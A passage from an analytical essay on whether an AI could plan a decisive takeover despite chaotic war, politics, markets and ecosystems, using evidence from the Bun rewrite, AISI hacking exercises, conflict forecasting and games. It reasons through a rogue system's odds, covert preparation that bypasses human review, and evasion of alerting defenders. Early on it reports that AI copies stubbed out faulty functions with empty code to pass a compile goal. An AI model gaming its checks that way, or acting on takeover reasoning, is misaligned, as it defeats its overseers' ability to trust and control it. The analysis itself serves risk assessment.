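The best recent evidence for the engineering argument comes from software. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code and has over 22 million monthly downloads. He wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that about 64 copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude, working at once, translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices.

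Little went to plan at first. Two minutes into the main run, copies of the model began to disturb one another's unfinished work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, when he told them to make every part of the program compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions for the copies that reviewed the code, and the problem stopped within hours. Once the parts compiled, the main job was to pass Bun's own test suite, which runs over a million checks and works whatever language Bun is written in. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

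Translating a program into another language is unusually easy to plan, because any question about what the new program should do can be answered by checking the old one. Even so, the tests missed 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. In one case, a necessary instruction was inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the program worked in testing but broke for users.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and his account makes his employer's product look good. Willison (2026) independently checked one part of his account. He found the Rust version of Bun inside Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that it runs on millions of devices, although Bun's team had not officially released it by 19 July.

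Most software projects gain far less from AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools together, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but started or worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more finished releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose but their total use didn't.

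Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people further down the chain, who still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate that AI's output and human effort replace each other poorly, with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. As an illustration, suppose that code X and human review H count equally in a finished product:

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If code and review both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because people can't review any more than before.

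Here human institutions are clearly the obstacle, and an actor who took people out of the process might remove it. The Bun project came close to doing this, with AI reviewers, a million automatic checks and one engineer who could approve the result himself. An actor seeking power also wouldn't need customers. But human review catches mistakes. Few projects have a million automatic checks to replace it, and nobody could write such checks in advance for a secret takeover.

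### How long a chain can get

Bun's translation allowed thousands of separate repairs, in almost any order. By contrast, each step of a hacking operation depends on the ones before it, so hacking is a better test of a long plan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built simulated company networks for AI models to attack. According to its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six out of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three out of ten.

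If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, Mythos's success rate per step would be 98.4% (0.984³² ≈ 0.6), and GPT-5.5's would be 96.3%. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, and the true rate per step for Mythos could plausibly be anywhere from about 96% to 99.6%. At 98.4%, a chain of 100 steps would succeed about 20% of the time, and a chain of 320 steps about 0.6%.

The 98.4% already includes retries, which makes it less discouraging for long plans than it looks. A model that fails at a step can usually try something else while its budget lasts, and AISI expects that a larger budget would improve the results further. If a model got ten independent tries at each step, each try would need only about a one-in-three chance of success for the model to reach 98.4%.

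Retrying failed steps, which helped the 20-stage plan so much, can also make a 1,000-step plan likely to succeed. If each attempt at a step has a 98.4% chance of success, allowing one independent retry per step raises the whole plan's chance from almost zero to 78%.

The answer changes if failures have consequences. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Suppose a hacker succeeds in half of all tries at each step and can retry without limit, but each failed try has a probability d of alerting someone who ends the attack. The hacker then completes each step with probability 1/(1 + d), and all 32 steps with probability 1/(1 + d)^32.

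| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 73% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 5% |

A defender who notices one failure in twenty would stop this attacker about four times in five, even though the attacker's skill at each step hasn't changed. So a plan that works reliably against a passive network can be unreliable against an alert one, and reliability on AISI's exercises doesn't necessarily carry over to a contest with an opponent.

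The steps may not be independent either. The second exercise, an attack on an industrial control system, has seven steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and Mythos completed it in three out of ten runs. That works out to 84% per step for the same model. Evidently steps vary in difficulty, and one hard step may account for most of the failures. If so, a plan with many easy steps could be quite likely to succeed, unless it also included a step that no amount of retrying would solve.

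### Results that would change the estimate

AISI could test some of this uncertainty by joining two copies of its 32-step exercise into one of 64 steps. If the steps were independent, Mythos would finish about 36% of the time. A rate near 60% would mean that failures come from a few obstacles that the model either can or can't overcome, and that long plans are more reliable than the simple calculation implies. A rate far below 36% would mean that small early mistakes make later steps harder, which would be the closest thing to sensitive dependence in a plan carried out in software.

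Construction would provide a slower test. If firms used AI systems with no reason to understate costs to plan and manage new power stations and chip factories, and nine in ten projects still went over budget, institutions would not be the main cause of overruns and engineering would be harder to plan than its supporters claim. If overruns shrank to the level seen in solar farms, the human record would be a poor guide to what AI systems could do.

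Missing knowledge causes the most failures in the second phase of drug trials, so that phase is the best test of AI-designed molecules. If AI-designed drugs passed it twice as often as other drugs, calculation would have started to replace experiment in the hardest part of the work. If they passed no more often, even very capable designers would still have to wait for patients' results.

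## How chaotic war, politics, markets and ecosystems are, and over what times

Sensitivity to tiny causes explains few failures in engineering. It might explain many more in war, politics, markets and ecosystems, but bad forecasts alone don't show this, because noise, missing data and poor models also cause them. Chadefaux (2017) drew a similar distinction for war in *Conflict forecasting and its limits*. Forecasts that fail because of their models, data or assumptions should gradually improve, but some aspects of conflict may always remain unpredictable.

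How far ahead events can be predicted matters as much as what sets that limit. The growth race took an actor that doubled its output every year from under two years to about seven, depending on its starting share. The open struggle at the end might last only days or weeks. A prediction horizon of one month would therefore cover all of a quick takeover but very little of the build-up.

### Battles on a computer

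Battles can't be rerun with small changes, so the clearest evidence of chaos in war comes from simulations. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) studied a very simple one for RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military. It showed that adding troops to one side could worsen that side's result, and linked this to chaos in the mathematical sense.

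Vinyard (2001), a US Marine officer, rebuilt the model for his thesis, *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*. A small, efficient Blue army faces a larger Red one. If B and R are the numbers of soldiers, then at each step

B becomes B − R/2048
R becomes R − B/512

so each Blue soldier does four times as much damage as each Red one. With only these two rules the battle is completely regular. The quantity 4B² − R² never changes sign, so in a fight to the finish Red wins if it starts with more than twice as many soldiers as Blue, and loses if it starts with fewer.

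The chaos comes from the commanders' decisions. Each side can call up five blocks of 300 reserves, and each block arrives 70 steps after it is called. Red calls for a block when it has no more than 2.5 soldiers for each Blue soldier, or when it has lost a fifth of its original force. It retreats when the ratio falls to 1.5 or when it has lost 30% of its force. Blue has similar rules.

Suppose Blue starts with 450 soldiers. If Red starts with 1,120, the ratio of Red to Blue is 2.49, so Red calls for reserves at once and gets 300 more soldiers 70 steps later. If Red starts with 1,130, the ratio is 2.51 and rising, so Red doesn't call for reserves and doesn't get the 300 soldiers. Blue's own reserves arrive after about 245 steps and bring the ratio down to almost exactly 1.5. Red then calls for reserves, but it has to retreat about ten steps later, long before they can arrive. If Red had started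 with 1,120, it would not have had to retreat at that stage.

To see how common such reversals are, Vinyard simulated 69,451 battles between armies of different sizes. When Blue has 900 soldiers, Red wins if it starts with more than about 2,800. When Blue has 450, the winner switches back and forth many times as Red's army grows from 700 to 1,800. But the reversals occur only where Blue has at most 500 soldiers and Red at most 1,800, which is about an eighth of the range he simulated. None occur when one army is strong enough to make the other retreat immediately.

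The steps have no fixed length in hours, which makes it hard to give the model a forecast horizon. Rounding errors in about the sixteenth digit were enough to affect the outcome after 3,278 steps. If the errors grew at a steady rate, the Lyapunov time would be about 90 steps. A commander who knew the size of both armies to within 1% could then forecast about 400 steps ahead. That is roughly six times as long as reserves take to arrive, or six days if reserves took a day. This is a very rough guess, and it applies only to a toy model.

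Dewar and colleagues cautioned that the chaos in their model may not reflect chaos on the battlefield, and later work gives this some support. Vinyard reports that another analyst, Cooper, made the reversals disappear by letting commanders count their reserves before deciding to retreat, as real commanders presumably do. Chance can also smooth out the reversals. When Vinyard let the rate at which soldiers kill one another vary slightly at random, his measures of disorder fell about ten-thousandfold on average, though carelessly randomising other settings raised them as much as a hundredfold. In the best cases, the model gave odds of winning, with a clear winner on either side of a band where either army might win. Someone with good odds could therefore still plan, even if they couldn't predict the winner of an even fight.

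Dewar and colleagues found that larger and more complex models can have the same problem. Vinyard mentions that analysts had recently found reversals in one of the US Army's large simulations.

### Forecasts of real wars

Real wars can't be rerun, but researchers have long records of war deaths. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of Norwegian and Swedish researchers, uses these records to forecast deaths month by month. It has also run two competitions for other forecasters.

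In the first competition, teams had to predict changes in the number of deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. Even very sophisticated models failed to foresee outbreaks in peaceful places. *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), is more favorable, reporting that models could learn to predict changes better than a baseline. It concludes that changes are somewhat predictable on a scale of months, but that there is probably a limit to how well any model can do.

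For the second competition, 13 teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, three to fourteen months ahead. The organisers asked for a probability distribution over death tolls instead of a single number, because 87% of the monthly country records contain no deaths while a few contain very many. The main score rewards forecasts that concentrate probability near the actual toll.

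The organisers also entered some crude benchmarks, including "conflictology", which takes a country's last 12 monthly death tolls and treats them as equally likely for every month to come. If a country had eleven months without deaths and one month with 600, the benchmark forecasts a one-in-twelve chance of 600 deaths in any future month. In February 2025, with several months still to run, PRIO ranked this benchmark first, both for whole countries and for the squares, about 55 km across near the equator, into which VIEWS divides Africa and the Middle East.

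Three months or more ahead, elaborate models of war did worse than conflictology, which uses last year's record as its forecast. Weather simulations similarly do worse than the historical climate more than about ten days ahead. This similarity doesn't show that war is chaotic. Physicists know the equations for weather and can measure how fast errors grow, but nobody has equations for war, so a better model might still beat conflictology.

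The World (2019), a news outlet, reports that researchers trained machine-learning models on large data sets from Indonesia and Colombia to predict violence, but the models were bad at predicting its timing. They did just as badly with only the first couple of years of data, so the researchers largely dismissed the idea that more data would help. One explanation they suggested is that both sides might hold off from attacking a place at a certain time because each expects the other to attack. If so, the unpredictability would be adversarial, and it could defeat any forecast that the fighters themselves can work out, however good the data are.

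Cederman and Weidmann (2017), in *Predicting armed conflict*, compare political violence with other things people try to predict, such as earthquakes. According to the University of Konstanz's *Essay in Science on conflict prediction*, they think prediction is possible "only within a very limited scope" because world history is complex and the data are poor.

War tends to recur in the same places, so it is hard to forecast better than by assuming that last year's record will repeat. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* compares forecasts that Hegre and others made in 2011 with what happened from 2010 to 2018, and finds them reasonably accurate. They did better on major wars than on minor ones, but missed some important regional shifts. Ward et al. (2013) report high accuracy for monthly forecasts up to six months ahead. High accuracy is easier to achieve than it sounds, though, because a forecast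 of no deaths anywhere would be right for 87% of the monthly country records in the VIEWS data.

Details are much harder to forecast. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. The forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. A method that searches history for similar sequences of violence did better, forecasting eight such squares. Forecasts for the coming year can also change quickly. ReliefWeb (2025), the UN's humanitarian information service, reported that the VIEWS projection of deaths in Sudan in 2026 had more than doubled within a month.

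For someone planning a seven-year build-up, these results are mixed. The planner could probably forecast which regions would have major wars, since the 2011 forecasts covered a similar length of time. The planner couldn't forecast when a war would start, and a war at the wrong moment might cut off supplies or bring a rival's army to the border. The records also contain very few wars between great powers, the kind a bid for dominance would be most likely to cause, so they provide little evidence about how well such wars can be forecast.

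### Politics: five years, or twenty-five

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, such as increase, decrease or little change. The average expert did little better than someone who gave the answers equal odds, and worse than simple statistical rules. In *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, Tetlock said that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts five years ahead.

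Five years would cover the quicker bids in the growth race but not the seven-year one. The five-year figure, however, comes from particular people answering particular questions and depends heavily on the questions, so it isn't a property of politics in the way that ten days is a property of the atmosphere.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts were about slow, rare changes, such as which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. As the forecast period grew longer, accuracy also fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

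The spread of nuclear weapons is easier to predict than changes in borders, probably because a country needs years to build reactors or enrichment plants and train people to run them, whereas a border can move after one coup or lost war. If so, this part of politics is predictable partly because it consists of engineering. A would-be conqueror also needs to know about it, since rivals with nuclear weapons are much harder to coerce.

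Some statistical prediction is possible even for borders. If each country had a 1% chance a year of losing territory, about 22% of countries would have lost some after 25 years. A forecaster could get this proportion right without knowing which countries they would be. That might be enough for someone who wanted to exploit weak states wherever they appeared, but not for someone who depended on one particular ally.

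Small causes sometimes have huge effects in politics, as when an election is almost even. George W. Bush became president in 2001 after winning Florida by 537 votes out of almost six million, and almost anything could have changed that result. A few hundred votes make no difference in an election that one side wins by 20 points. Close elections aren't enough to show that politics is chaotic. For that, someone would have to measure how small political differences grow over time, and nobody seems to have done so.

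Slow variables may also change faster during a bid for dominance. Borders and alliances that normally change once in a generation might change within months if governments saw one actor pulling away from the rest. All of these forecasts concern a world in which no country doubled its output every year, so the 25-year record is most useful for the early, quiet part of a build-up.

### Markets and whole economies

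Economists' tests for simple chaos in price series have found little. Adversarial unpredictability fits markets better, and researchers have measured its effect. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 variables that researchers had shown to predict share returns. Compared with the original studies' data, returns from trading on these variables were 26% lower in the period between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

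The first drop gives a rough upper limit on how much of the patterns' returns came from luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference of 32 percentage points between the two drops to traders who learned of the patterns from the published papers. So a large part of the decay happened because too many people had the same knowledge, not because of any limit on knowledge.

Markets therefore have no fixed prediction horizon. A pattern may last for years if only one trader knows it but vanish in days if everybody does, whereas secrecy doesn't lengthen the horizon of a weather forecast. An AI system with better methods than anyone else has an advantage in markets as long as others can't copy its methods or infer them from its trades. The advantage probably shrinks as its trades get larger, because large trades move prices and attract attention.

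Forecasts of a whole economy can hold up for much longer. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2024), tested six forecasting models on long annual records of ten economic variables from several countries. They checked whether each model was well calibrated, meaning, for example, that its 90% forecast ranges contained the actual result about 90% of the time. Some simple models appeared reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but none of the six did at 50 years.

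The successful models are very simple. One of them, for variables that tend to return to a usual level, assumes that a fixed share of any departure from that level disappears each year. If the share is 20%, a rate that is five points above normal today will be about half a point above normal in ten years. The forecast for 25 years ahead is practically the historical average, much like a forecast of next July's weather based on the climate.

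A random walk worked for other variables, which drift without returning to an average. It treats each year's change as unpredictable from earlier changes. The uncertainty grows with the square root of time, so the range for 25 years ahead is five times as wide as the range for next year. This is far slower than errors grow in a chaotic system. A business can use such a forecast to judge whether a country will be roughly as rich in 25 years as it is now, but not to predict the year of the next recession.

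The failure at 50 years doesn't necessarily mean that economies become unpredictable at some point in between. A century and a half of records contains only three separate 50-year periods, which leaves little data for building or testing a model. Institutions also change over 50 years, and a model that assumes they stay the same will give ranges that are too narrow.

Twenty-five years is longer than most of the bids in the growth race, so the economic background to a bid seems predictable enough, within broad limits. But no country in those data doubled its output every year, as the actor would in an industrial explosion, so a range based on them would exclude the explosion almost by definition. The actor could forecast it better than anyone else, because it would know its own plans.

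### Plankton, insects and mammals

Ecosystems provide the best evidence of chaos in the strict sense. But populations also change with the weather, and AI Impacts notes that it is hard to distinguish chaos within a food web from the effects of chaos in its environment. In *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (2008), Elisa Benincà and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a food web of bacteria, plankton and other small organisms from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank under constant conditions. They sampled the tank twice a week for more than 2,300 days.

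The populations in the tank kept rising and falling by several orders of magnitude, although external conditions stayed constant. From the records, Benincà and colleagues estimated positive Lyapunov exponents of similar size for every species, which means that small differences in the populations grew over time. They could forecast the populations only 15 to 30 days ahead, slightly further than the local weather can be forecast.

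In *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems* (2022), Tanya Rogers, Bethany Johnson and Stephan Munch applied several tests for chaos to 172 population records from around the world. More than 30% showed evidence of chaos, which was most common in plankton and insects and least common in birds and mammals. Traditional models that track a single population by its own past numbers identified fewer than 10% of the records as chaotic, which may be why earlier researchers thought chaos was rare.

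Rogers and colleagues also found that in the chaotic populations, the growth rate of errors falls with body mass, in proportion to mass to the power −1/6. A species that weighs a kilogram would therefore have a Lyapunov time about ten times longer than one that weighs a milligram. If forecasts for the smaller species failed after one month, forecasts for the larger might last ten. Most of the records come from outdoors, so some of the apparent chaos may come from the environment, but this makes little difference to how far ahead populations can be forecast.

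These horizons are far shorter than the time an industrial build-up takes. A planner who released self-replicating organisms in a bid for dominance could be unable to predict their numbers more than a few weeks ahead, even before the organisms had evolved much. But most of the 172 records showed no clear evidence of chaos, and only the biological routes to dominance depend on ecosystems.

### Players who never settle

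In war, politics and markets, unlike among plankton, participants try to outguess one another and learn from what the others do. Learning can itself produce chaos, as Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer showed with simulated players in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013).

Two players play a game repeatedly, each with many possible moves. The payoffs are set at random and then stay fixed. Each player keeps a score Q for every move. After each round, the player reduces the old scores by a fraction α, which represents forgetting, and adds what each move would have earned against the opponent's recent play. The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where β measures how strongly the player prefers moves with high scores. If α is 0.1 and one move regularly earns 0.2 more than another, its score ends up 2 points higher. If β is 1, the player then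 chooses it about seven times as often.

Players who forget quickly or respond weakly settle into one stable pattern of play, wherever they start. Players with long memories and strong responses settle into one of a huge number of stable patterns, depending on where they start, if what is good for one tends to be good for the other. If one's gain tends to be the other's loss, these players may never settle, and their play can become chaotic in so many dimensions that it is effectively random. Payoffs then change little for long periods and shift in sudden bursts, which Galla and Farmer compare to turbulence and to financial markets.

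*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2018), by James Sanders, Farmer and Galla, extends the calculation to more players. The range of settings in which learning settles down shrinks as players are added, and vanishes as their number goes to infinity. On this account, a world with dozens of governments and thousands of firms should be harder to predict than one with two great blocs.

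This is chaos in the strict sense, and it comes from conflict itself, so it is the best theoretical support for the claim that nobody can plan a path through politics and war. But the players follow a simple learning rule and never think ahead, and nobody has shown that governments or generals learn this way. Random payoffs also make it unlikely that either player has a move that wins whatever the other does. A player with such a move would soon play it almost every time, and the game would settle. Similarly, reversals stopped in Dewar and colleagues' battles where one army was strong enough to force an immediate retreat.

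Galla and Farmer's games run in rounds, so how many days ahead they can be predicted depends on how long a round takes. Governments often need months to change a policy, see how others respond and change it again. If AI systems made the decisions on all sides and needed only a day for each round, a contest that can be predicted ten rounds ahead would become unpredictable after ten days instead of most of a year. Domains that look slow enough to forecast today might therefore become much harder to forecast during a race for decisive strategic advantage.

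## Whether greater skill wins where outcomes cannot be forecast

The more skilful side may win a contest most of the time even if nobody can forecast it. Suppose a gambler has a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet, and nobody can predict any single bet better than that. The gambler is ahead 51% of the time after one bet, and about 98% of the time after 10,000 independent bets of the same size.

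This happens because luck adds up more slowly than skill. If the gambler's chance of winning is e above one half, then over n bets the expected lead is 2en, while luck typically moves the result by only about √n. The lead is therefore 2e√n times a typical swing. With e = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the lead is twice a typical swing, and the gambler ends up behind only about one time in 40. A gambler who wins 60% of bets needs only 100 bets to be equally safe, and one who wins 50.1% needs a million.

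The 2020 conference paper *Limits of the Technological Singularity* argues that, because of chaos, superintelligent machines may plan only slightly better than people. Part of its evidence is that once a chess program was examining about half a million positions per move, doubling the search changed its choice of move only about 5% of the time. But the paper also estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games. At 65%, that player would win a 25-game match about 94% of the time. So a small advantage in each decision can add up to a large one over enough decisions.

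### Many small bets or one large one

The calculation assumes that the gambler can always afford the next bet. Now let two sides start with equal resources and stake a fixed amount on each bet until one of them has nothing left. If each side can afford to lose N bets in a row, and the stronger side wins each bet with probability p, it wins the whole contest with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^N)

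| Share of starting resources staked on each bet | Stronger side wins 51% of bets | Stronger side wins 55% of bets |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 51% | 55% |
| A tenth | 60% | 88% |
| A hundredth | 98% | Almost 100% |

Some wars look like the bottom row. Germany's submarine campaign in the Atlantic during the Second World War involved hundreds of convoys over more than five years, so the Allies' improvements in radar and codebreaking had time to affect the outcome. A coup looks more like the top row, because plotters who fail rarely get to try again. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and almost exactly half succeeded.

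In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the covert preparation resembles many small bets, and the open phase resembles a single large one, where a small advantage in skill helps little. A large advantage helps more, and people who expect a superintelligence to win easily assume its advantage would be large.

The less skilful side can also choose the kind of contest. If it knows it will lose a long series of small bets, its best chance is to stake everything early. A government that saw itself falling behind might threaten nuclear war, or bomb the rival's chip factories while it still could. Unpredictability would then help the weaker side, but only if it took a gamble that it might prefer to avoid.

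Starting resources matter too. Suppose a rogue system holds 1 unit against the world's 99 and stakes one unit at a time. If it wins 51% of bets, it gets everything about 4% of the time, and if it wins 60%, about 33% of the time. If it starts with 10 units against 90 and wins 60% of bets, it succeeds about 98% of the time. Nearly all the danger to such a system comes at the beginning, when a short run of bad luck would leave it with nothing.

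Real encounters are not independent, however. An army that loses one battle may be weaker in the next, so a long war can contain fewer independent trials than battles. Opponents also learn, so a side that wins 60% of encounters in the first year may win 51% in the third.

### What happened in games

Games give the clearest evidence about skill because two players can meet repeatedly on the same terms. Go is a two-player game with no hidden information. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. Soon afterwards, an improved version won 60 fast online games against professionals and lost none.

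Poker adds hidden cards and a lot of luck. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four specialists. It won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet that players use as a unit). If the result of one hand typically varies by about 12 big blinds, a player with this advantage would be ahead after 100 hands only about 55% of the time. After 10,000 hands the figure would be 89%, and after 120,000 the player would almost never be behind, even though nobody can predict the next card.

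More players seem to reduce the margin. In 2019, Pluribus, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against five professionals at a time. It won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, a third of Libratus's rate, though the comparison is rough because the opponents and methods were different.

Stratego is a board game in which each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the other can't see. DeepMind's DeepNash won 84% of its 50 ranked games against people online in 2022, well below the 60 wins out of 60 in Go. But a program described in late 2025 won 15 of 20 games against one of the most successful Stratego players ever, drawing four and losing one. Part of the earlier gap between Go and Stratego probably came from immature methods rather than hidden information.

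Diplomacy is the game that most resembles world politics. Its seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Meta's Cicero played 40 anonymous online games in 2022 and took 25.8% of the points on average, against 12.4% for each of its human opponents. An equal share would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than once. This is a strong result, but Cicero didn't dominate the way AlphaGo did. One likely reason is that Diplomacy players can gang up on whoever is ahead, as countries can.

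All these programs could practise before they played, a point the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. Nobody can practise seizing a country ten million times, and the rules would change while they were learning.

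In other respects the open world favours a clever player more than a game does. A Go program can't bribe the referee, copy itself onto the opponent's computer or start a second game somewhere else. Games also have a fixed starting position, and both players know exactly who has won. In politics a side can win the contest it was fighting and find that another one mattered more.

### A fund that is right half the time

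Financial markets come closest to the 10,000 bets. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after them from 1988 to 2018. Zuckerman also reports that Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, said it was right about 50.75% of the time. If the trades had been independent even-money bets, a trader with that advantage would need about 18,000 of them to be 98% sure of a profit, and Medallion made many more than that every year.

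The fund is private, so outsiders have to rely on Zuckerman's figures. Luck is a poor explanation for three decades of results like these, even though this is the most successful of thousands of funds and some would be expected to do well by chance.

Medallion's trades were not always independent. In August 2007, many funds held similar positions, and when some sold, prices moved against the rest. Medallion lost roughly a fifth of its value within days, though it made a large profit over the year. An equally skilled trader who had borrowed too much would have lost everything that week.

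Renaissance has never found a way to make Medallion very large. It has kept the fund at around $10 billion by paying out the profits, mostly to its own employees. If it had been able to reinvest $10 billion at 39% a year, it would have had about $7 trillion after 20 years. Renaissance's much larger funds for outside investors have done far worse. In 2020, Medallion reportedly gained 76% while the main outside fund lost about a fifth. The price movements that Medallion exploits are small and brief, and a bigger buyer would push the price up before it had finished buying. Medallion had made a little over $100 billion by 2018, less than the US military spends in two months.

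AI forecasters now also trade on markets where people bet on events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the firm FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at one such market, Kalshi. A developer behind another firm, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. If prices were fair, any strategy would have at most about a one in 55,000 chance of doing that. Kalshi has enough customers that a few might manage it by luck, so a single account like this is weak evidence of skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a company founder's claim that his system was beating the stock market by 25%, which he conceded could be luck. The sums are also small, and if prediction markets work like stock markets, the advantage will shrink as the stakes grow.

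### Forecasting: the gap closes

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are relatively few real-world mental tasks in which AI can far surpass people, as it has in chess. In many others, they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the events are partly random, and they think people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

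The best evidence on the first prediction comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs regular contests between AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters. In February, Metaculus (2026) said that professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by the middle of 2027. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) then described the January to April contest, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions, and the organisers compared their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. The organisers chose those bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the 99 could not influence the choice.

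The score is based on the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1 means about 1% less.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
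| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The difference was not statistically significant in either season of 2026. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins on the rest. Professionals were still stronger individually, though the number who beat every individual bot fell from nine of the ten in the spring to four in the summer.

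Hindustan Times reports that an AI system also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. This is weaker evidence than the contest with professionals, since many people who enter the Cup forecast only a few of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a fairly simple bot of Metaculus's own came 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%, but was also 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

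A third test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs on a changing set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July the institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. A year earlier, its author had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the answer, but he also says the recent tournaments were closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests.

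So far, AI has caught up with trained teams but hasn't clearly passed them. *AI is not normal technology* counts Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or about to be. That seems premature for forecasting, where they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. One would expect a tie if both had reached the same floor of irreducible error, but one would also see a tie for a season or two if AI were improving past people whose skill stayed the same. If the bots' score is still near zero in two years, despite much better models, the case for a floor will be strong.

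There is reason to doubt that people in general are near the limit that chaos sets on forecasting. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that the best human forecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. In the pinball formula, seeing five times as far would take an enormous improvement in measurement, but here talent and good habits were enough. This suggests that ordinary forecasters fall short at these distances mostly because they lack information and method, not because of chaos. The best forecasters, however, may have little room left to improve in these ways.

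AI could have an advantage even if it only matched human forecasters' accuracy, because it is cheaper and faster. A team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and needs weeks for a problem, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. *Telling the Future* estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. Someone who can make a thousand decent forecasts while a rival makes ten can place many more small bets.

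### Persuasion: more words, not better ones

AI has beaten experts most clearly at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

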